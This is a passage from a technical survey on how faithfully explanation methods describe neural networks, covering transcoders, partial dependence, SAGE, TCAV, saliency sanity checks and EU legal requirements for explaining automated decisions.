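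SpArX measures how closely its merged units match the original ones by adding up the squared differences between their activations. With 80% of the hidden units removed from networks for three datasets, the totals were 0.02, 2.34 and 0.05, against 3.00, 116.20 and 1.20 for a standard pruning method. This measure gives SpArX an advantage, because SpArX uses the same differences to decide which units to merge. The totals also cover only inputs from each dataset, and units that behave alike on those inputs may differ on others.

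For a network trained on COMPAS data, they merged 20 hidden units into three, and the result agreed with the original on 94.6% of cases. The published graph also omits weak connections, so it is simpler than the model they tested. To support their interpretation of the graph, they point out that more than 99% of people with two of the properties it highlights reoffended. This is evidence about the data, and a network trained on that data could have learned something else.

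### Replacing one layer at a time

For language models, researchers usually replace single layers and leave the rest of the network in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored transcoders for this purpose. A transcoder is a wider layer with few active units, and Shi and colleagues write it as

TC(h) = D·ReLU(U·h + b) + c

Here h is the input to the MLP layer. Each row of U is the direction one feature reads, and the matching column of D is the direction it writes. Researchers record the MLP's inputs and outputs on a large amount of text, then train the transcoder to predict the outputs from the inputs, with a penalty for having many active features.

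Sparse autoencoders, an older method, find features in activations but don't replace the layer. To trace how one such feature affects another across an MLP, a researcher has to go through a large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. With transcoders, feature i adds

zᵢ·(uⱼ·Dᵢ)

to the input of a later feature j through the residual stream, where zᵢ is the first feature's activation. The part in brackets is a virtual weight, so it is the same for every text. Attention and normalisation still depend on the text, but the MLP's non-linearity no longer lies between the two features.

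Transcoders also seem better than sparse autoencoders at recovering what a layer does. Korznikov and colleagues checked this in their sparse model, where the vectors each MLP neuron writes are known. On average, the transcoder's vectors were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than the autoencoder's were.

### A feature the network doesn't have

Olah found a simple case in which a transcoder gives the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned the correct features, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point p, with the value 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognises p and writes p:

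p·ReLU(λ·p·x − b)

The penalty on active features explains why. The correct mechanism needs three active features at the point p, while memorising p needs only one. The other features rotated so that they stayed off at p.

At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so with λ = 1 and b = 2 the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the network's outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1, but the memorising feature writes 1.1 to all three. The transcoder gives the correct outputs at p but explains them incorrectly, since it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

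Jacobians reveal this error. At p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for these inputs and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's Jacobian has ones in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing full Jacobians would take an enormous amount of compute, so Olah compared their effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. The memorising feature disappeared, but some of the correct features were still slightly rotated.

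The Jacobian penalty may not carry over easily to real models. A transcoder can satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active, so they affect the Jacobian and little else. Olah also thinks an exact match may be undesirable, because superposition blurs the real model's Jacobian. A language model may also have memorised a repeated text, in which case a memorising feature would be correct. Finding such a feature in a transcoder doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

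### Several steps turned into one

A single-layer transcoder's computation can differ from the network's only within one layer. A cross-layer transcoder's computation can differ in more ways, because each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders because the same feature often appears in several successive layers, and this design represents it only once.

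A longer online version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives the details of the toy network whose steps such a transcoder skipped. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 or −1. Its first layer has four units, ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same pair for c and d. The second layer has one:

ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

where e, f, g and h are the first layer's outputs. If both XORs are true, two of the four are 1 and the result is 1. If only one is true, the result is 0.

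The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and output the final answer directly. Another four detected when one of the XORs was false. The transcoder therefore implies that the second layer does nothing with the first layer's results, but the real network can't produce the answer when the second layer's unit is removed. Separate transcoders for each layer did capture the second step.

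The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut, because an active feature can write to additional layers with little increase in the penalty. A common version of the penalty joins all of a feature's output vectors into one and uses the length of the result. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers then has a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4. The researchers propose adding up the lengths of the individual vectors instead. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

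In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model looks up the word from the licence's wording. The separate transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This favours the second account, but the researchers acknowledge that the model's true mechanism is unknown.

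Single-layer transcoders of real models also have problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match, between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B. The features that copy single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. When the researchers trained a million-feature transcoder twice, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs, and nearly half of these were copies of neurons.

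The remaining features can still be meaningful. In one test, most two-word phrases had a transcoder feature that responded to them, and almost none had a neuron that did. But a feature can describe something in the text without being a step in the layer's computation. Unlike a parameter subcomponent, it doesn't have to be part of the original weights. The Jacobian test is not conclusive either. Superposition may lower the score, and the researchers did not test how well the features predict the effects of changing the model.

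### Agreement on familiar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports that simplifying a small transformer that matches 20 types of brackets changed its predictions considerably more on new inputs than on familiar ones. Reducing the model's attention keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four left nearly 100% of its predictions unchanged on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

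A different simplification, in which each position attends to only one other, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on new structures but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network generalises to deeper nesting.

Models trained on Java code showed the same problem less consistently. When they predicted words that had appeared earlier in a function, simplifying one attention head left 75% of the correct predictions unchanged on Java but as few as 61% on other languages. There was no clear drop on more deeply nested Java code. The researchers suggest that simplification keeps the strongest features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses weaker ones that matter only in harder cases. They simplified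 one part of the model at a time, so replacing a whole network could produce larger differences.

### Is a partly faithful substitute worth having?

Rudin argues that a substitute model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If a substitute is right 90% of the time, users can't trust any of its explanations unless they can tell which 10% are wrong. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, and reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

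The distillation results support this argument for tabular data. On the pneumonia and credit data, the additive model is as accurate as the network, so a hospital or lender could use it instead, and its curves would explain its predictions exactly. On the bike data, the network is much more accurate, but the curves explain it badly.

However, people who have to check a model often can't replace it. They can still run both models on any case and disregard the substitute when the outputs differ. Even an imperfect substitute can suggest what to test. Based on credit-scoring rules, Tan and colleagues expected a network's prediction to fall as the time since a customer's most recent account opening increased, but the curve from the distilled substitute rose. They then varied this input in the network itself, and the prediction rose for 70% of the samples, which is direct evidence of the problem.

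Large language and image models have no readable substitute of similar ability. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], with transcoders and compared the pictures from the original and modified models for 512 prompts. The pictures kept their composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Such a substitute may be accurate enough for studying how the model arranges a scene, but not how it draws textures such as fur.

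But similar pictures are evidence only of behavioural faithfulness, and Olah's memorising feature would pass the same kind of test. Rudin suggests calling substitutes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those terms suit trees and additive curves but not transcoders, because researchers use transcoders to make claims about mechanism, which they can test only by changing the original network.

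## Global explanations by inputs and concepts

Researchers can also summarise a network's predictions without fitting a second model, by changing the inputs, running the network and averaging the results. These summaries depend only on the function the network computes, so reordering or rescaling its hidden units can't affect them. For the same reason, they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps, so they can have at most behavioural faithfulness.

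### The average effect of one input

The best-known summary is partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To calculate it for x₁ at the value v, a researcher sets x₁ to v in every row of a dataset, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the network's outputs:

PD₁(v) = E[f(v, x₂, …, xₚ)]

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. If the function is additive, the curve is the input's own curve plus a constant. But for f = x₁·x₂, the result is

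PD₁(v) = v·E[x₂]

If both inputs are symmetric about zero, E[x₂] is zero and the curve is flat. The curve for x₂ is also flat. Someone who looked at both plots would conclude that the network ignores its inputs, as in the XOR example.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw one line for each row of the dataset instead of an average. For f = x₁·x₂, the lines for x₁ slope up where x₂ is positive and down where it is negative, so the interaction is visible. The plot still doesn't identify the other input involved, and with thousands of rows the lines are hard to tell apart. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives ICE 4 out of 5 for not missing real effects and partial dependence 3, but gives both only 2 for brevity.

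Partial dependence has another problem when inputs are correlated. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the network computes

f = x₁ + 100·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

On this data the ReLU unit is always off, so the output is x₁. To calculate the partial dependence at x₁ = 1, however, the researcher pairs that value with every value of x₂ and averages the outputs. One of these pairs is (1, 0), where the output is 51. The average is 13.5, although the network outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1 in the data.

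Accumulated local effects, a method by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, stay closer to the data. The researcher divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each row in an interval, they measure how much the output changes when x₁ moves from one end of the interval to the other. They average these changes within each interval and add up the averages from left to right. As the intervals shrink, this becomes

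ALE₁(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ to v, and the constant makes the curve average zero. In the example, the curve rises by exactly 1 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, as the output does.

The 13.5 is calculated correctly, since the network would output 51 if given the input (1, 0). A safety tester might want to know that, but partial dependence averages such cases with others, so the tester would do better to look for them directly.

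Accumulated local effects can also show an effect that partial dependence misses. Suppose again that f = x₁·x₂, with two inputs that are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The derivative for x₁ is x₂, which equals x₁ on this data, so the curve is v²/2 minus a constant. The curves for the two inputs add up to v² − 1/3, which is the network's output minus its average. Partial dependence is still flat. But if the inputs are independent, the average of x₂ is zero at every value of x₁, so accumulated local effects are flat too.

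### Interactions and overall importance

Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a measure of interaction, the H-statistic, in 2008. It compares the partial dependence on two inputs together with the sum of their separate curves:

H² = Σ(PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂²

The sums run over the rows of the dataset, after shifting each partial dependence to average zero. H² is 0 if the two effects add up, and 1 if the joint effect consists entirely of interaction. For f = x₁·x₂ with independent inputs of −1 or 1, H² is 1, so the H-statistic detects the interaction that the curves miss. Because H² is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much the interaction matters, and it would also be 1 for f = 0.001·x₁·x₂.

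SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2020, measures how much each input contributes to a network's accuracy. It first hides all the inputs by averaging the network's output over their possible values. It then reveals them one at a time and records how much the loss falls at each step. An input's score is the average fall in loss when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

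Suppose that x₁·x₂ is also the correct answer and the loss is squared error. With inputs of −1 or 1, revealing one input doesn't reduce the error, and revealing the second removes the whole error of 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

The next table applies all four methods to f = x₁·x₂ with independent inputs, first when they are −1 or 1 and then when they are 2 or 4:

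| | Inputs −1 or 1 | Inputs 2 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on x₁ | flat | rises by 3 per unit |
| Accumulated local effect of x₁ | flat | rises by 3 per unit |
| H² | 1 | 0.05 |
| SAGE score of each input | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The function is the same in both columns. With inputs of 2 or 4, each input's own effect is ±3 and the interaction is ±1, so H² is 1/(9 + 9 + 1). Each number correctly describes average behaviour on one distribution of inputs. A user who applies the explanation to a different population may be badly misled, even though the network hasn't changed.

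SAGE scores measure how much an input improves the network's predictions, not how much it changes the output. If the correct answer is x₁ but the network computes x₁ + x₂, both inputs affect the output equally. With independent inputs of −1 or 1, however, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1, since x₂ only adds error. Correlation can also distort the scores. If a network uses only x₁ and ignores an exact copy of it, x₂, then revealing x₂ also reveals x₁, so the ignored input gets half the credit. Averaging over x₁ as though it were independent of x₂ fixes this, but brings back the unrealistic input combinations that distort partial dependence.

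### Grouping explanations of single predictions

A single average can also hide differences in how a network treats groups of cases. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, take local attributions, which score each input's importance to one prediction, and sort them into groups.

They get the local attributions from existing methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs near one input. Integrated gradients compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

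IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) attributes 0.5 to each input, while a baseline of (1, 0) attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

Ibrahim and colleagues scale the absolute values in each attribution to sum to one. They then compare how the attributions rank the inputs, giving more weight to disagreements about important inputs. A clustering algorithm divides the attributions into groups, and the most central member of each group serves as its explanation. The result might be that one input matters most in 54% of cases and another in the rest. One drawback is that their main distance measure gives two attributions with the same order a distance of zero, so it treats a split of 90% and 10% as identical to one of 51% and 49%.

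They first tested the method on artificial data with two inputs, A and B. Only A predicted the answer in half of the cases, and only B in the other half. They trained a network with four hidden units to 99% accuracy and applied LIME to 2,000 cases. From the LIME results, their method found a group of 953 cases with 93% of the importance on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. When they changed the data so that A was the useful input in 75% of cases, the method put 72% of the cases in the A group.

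The result was much worse with integrated gradients, where the groups contained 610 and 1,390 cases instead of about 1,000 each, even with a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction. Results with DeepLIFT, another method that needs a baseline, also varied greatly with the baseline used. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this data has no natural baseline. The global explanation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice in the local method, and on real data nobody would know the correct group sizes.

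Their other tests are weaker evidence of faithfulness. For a network that identifies poisonous mushrooms, an average of 7 of the 10 most important inputs matched those of a separate model based on decision trees. But as they note, two equally accurate models can learn different interactions. On a dataset of iris flowers, a linear classifier gave petal length its largest weight for one species, while the network's explanation gave it only 3% of the importance. The comparison can't show whether the explanation is wrong or the two models work differently.

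They also showed 55 people an explanation of a credit model and asked them to remove the three least important inputs. In 94% of cases, people picked the three that contained only random noise. In a second study, 55 credit specialists were split almost evenly between preferring this method, an older one and neither. The first study shows that people can read the charts and that the charts ranked the noise last. The second measures only how intuitive people find the explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using that to test faithfulness.

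### Do attributions depend on the weights?

Grouping can't repair unfaithful local attributions. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking attributions by replacing a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the attributions before and after. An attribution that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

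Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced the same picture however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The pictures from plain gradients and integrated gradients changed at first, then stayed surprisingly similar through much of the randomisation, though those from plain gradients changed the most in the end. The researchers suggest that all these pictures mostly reflect low-level structure in the image, such as edges, which an image network's architecture picks up even with random weights.

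In *A Note About* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had measured it. Integrated gradients always gives zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, which was a black image. About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, so any two attributions for the same picture agree on most pixels, whatever the weights. Adebayo and colleagues also took the absolute values of the attributions, which hides whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction.

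The rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' attributions fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it settled at about 0.4. They traced this remaining correlation to the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which is the same for both networks. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image had an average correlation of 0.42.

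The reply is convincing, but it covers only integrated gradients on handwritten digits. It doesn't answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, and Sundararajan and Taly say it doesn't show that attributions are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues later replaced their paper with a longer one, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which they say addresses these objections. Both sides' results are also relevant to grouped attributions, because Ibrahim and colleagues discard the signs too, and on the digits the signs best separated a trained network from a random one.

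Passing this test only shows that an attribution depends on the weights. The connection-weight score would pass easily, even though it can assign zero to an input that matters. Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, which requires two networks with identical outputs to have identical attributions. This is sensible for explaining behaviour, but it means the attributions can't show which of two mechanisms with the same outputs a network uses.

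### Testing for concepts

Importance scores are of little use when the inputs are pixels, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which instead measures the influence of concepts such as "striped". Fresz and colleagues classify TCAV as a global method when it describes a whole class or model.

The researcher collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't, and records the network's activations for both at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. For a picture x, let h(x) be the activations at that layer and g the rest of the network, up to the logit of a class such as "zebra". The sensitivity is

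S(x) = ∇g(h(x))·v

which measures how fast the logit rises when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The size of the sensitivity doesn't count, so a tiny effect in every picture scores higher than a large effect in most of them.

The choice of example pictures can determine the result. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for stripes and one for grass, and the zebra logit changes by −0.1 per unit of stripes and by 1 per unit of grass. If the examples of "striped" are animals standing on grass, the concept vector is (0.71, 0.71), the sensitivity is 0.64 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. If the examples are striped fabrics photographed indoors, the vector is (1, 0), the sensitivity is −0.1, and the score is 0. Kim and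 colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures to guard against chance results, but this doesn't help here because every repetition uses the same flawed examples of stripes.

Even with well-chosen examples, the classifier's direction can be misleading, as in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example. If one unit responds to stripes plus something unrelated, and another responds only to the unrelated thing, the concept vector points along (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first unit. If the logit is the first activation plus twice the second, adding stripes raises the logit even though the sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative. Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern would give the correct direction here.

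TCAV uses the network's activations, so it isn't limited to the relation between inputs and outputs. But it can faithfully describe only the direction in which the later layers respond to a small change in one layer's activations, on one set of pictures. It can't show how the network detects or uses stripes.

### "Main parameters" in European law

Regulators have also asked for global explanations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the platform-to-business regulation, covers services such as online marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Article 5 requires them to disclose the main parameters that determine how they rank offers or websites, and the relative importance of those parameters.

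The regulation's recitals define a main parameter as "any general criteria, processes, specific signals incorporated into algorithms" or other mechanisms that adjust a ranking, so the term does not refer to learned numbers. Examples include quality indicators and the effect of payments. Providers should select the few parameters that matter most from what may be a much larger number, and base their description on actual data about each parameter's relevance. They don't have to disclose their algorithms, but commercial interests can never justify refusing to name the main parameters. Article 5 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these rules.

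Article 27 of the 2022 Digital Services Act places a similar duty on online platforms that recommend content. They must state which criteria matter most in deciding what users see, and why.

The law here requires something closer to a SAGE ranking than to a table of weights, and it has the same limits as a SAGE ranking. A marketplace could truthfully state that price matters more than delivery time on average across all searches, even if delivery time matters more for people looking for a last-minute gift.

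The older of the two duties may soon disappear. Göhsl explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a package of changes to EU digital law would repeal the 2019 regulation, although the Digital Markets Act relies on it for definitions. The repeal was still in the title of the Council of the EU's June compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Digital Services Act isn't among the laws listed there. In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council still had to negotiate the package with Parliament.

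### Is a formula an explanation?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on whether disclosing a model's mathematics is enough of an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency would say little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weighting. According to the Austrian court, the agency's information even suggested that the customer was creditworthy.

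The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", even if the calculation is complex. If the information involves trade secrets, the agency must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

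The ruling therefore rejects the full list of parameters as an explanation, even though it would be perfectly faithful. It also rules out a readable explanation that isn't true of the model, since the principles must be those actually applied. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a local explanation, which a company can check by running the model. Fresz and colleagues had argued a year earlier that such "what if" statements alone may not be enough, because they reveal so little about how the model reached its decision.

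### What the law needs and the methods lack

Fresz and colleagues worked out what kind of explanation each of three areas of law requires:

| Area of law | Purpose of the explanation | Suggested type |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | Let a director check whether a recommendation is plausible | Importance of inputs to one decision |
| Data protection | Let a person understand a decision and object to it | "What if" statements and importance of inputs |
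| Product safety and liability | Find defects and, if possible, rule them out | Global explanations or readable models |

All three need correct explanations, and correctness is where they find current methods weakest. They also see a lack of reliable estimates of how confident a model is in its prediction and how likely an explanation is to be correct. The gap is widest for product safety. They know of no global method for black-box models that is both guaranteed to be correct and practical to compute, so they expect explanations to reveal some defects but not to prove that there are none.

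One suggested stopgap is to use several methods and check whether their results agree, though they can agree and still be wrong. For the product x₁·x₂, for example, partial dependence and accumulated local effects can both show no effect for either input. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, as partial dependence and the H-statistic do.

Sovrano and colleagues did a similar exercise for the EU's AI Act. They derived requirements from three sets of articles and rated ten methods against them. The Act's rules on technical documentation, for example, call for a global explanation before the system is in use. It should name only inputs that matter, miss none of them, cover the model's whole reasoning in detail, and stay stable under small changes and deliberate manipulation. (The EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone some rules for high-risk systems, according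 to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*.)

None of the ten methods got full marks for covering the model's whole reasoning, and five got the lowest mark for stability. SHAP, which applies the idea behind SAGE to single predictions, had the best overall score for technical documentation (0.76 out of 1), and partial dependence came third (0.70).

These scores are opinions based on a reading of the literature, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then changed every one of them. They found that the rankings didn't depend on how heavily they weighted each legal requirement, but this doesn't test the scores themselves. The scale is also generous, because a method that lacks a property entirely still gets 0.2 for it.

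The larger problem is that the overall score is an average, so a method that misses effects can still score well by being stable and detailed. The flat curve for x₁·x₂ is perfectly stable, and a company could document it in any amount of detail. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores don't prove compliance and are meant only to help practitioners choose between methods.
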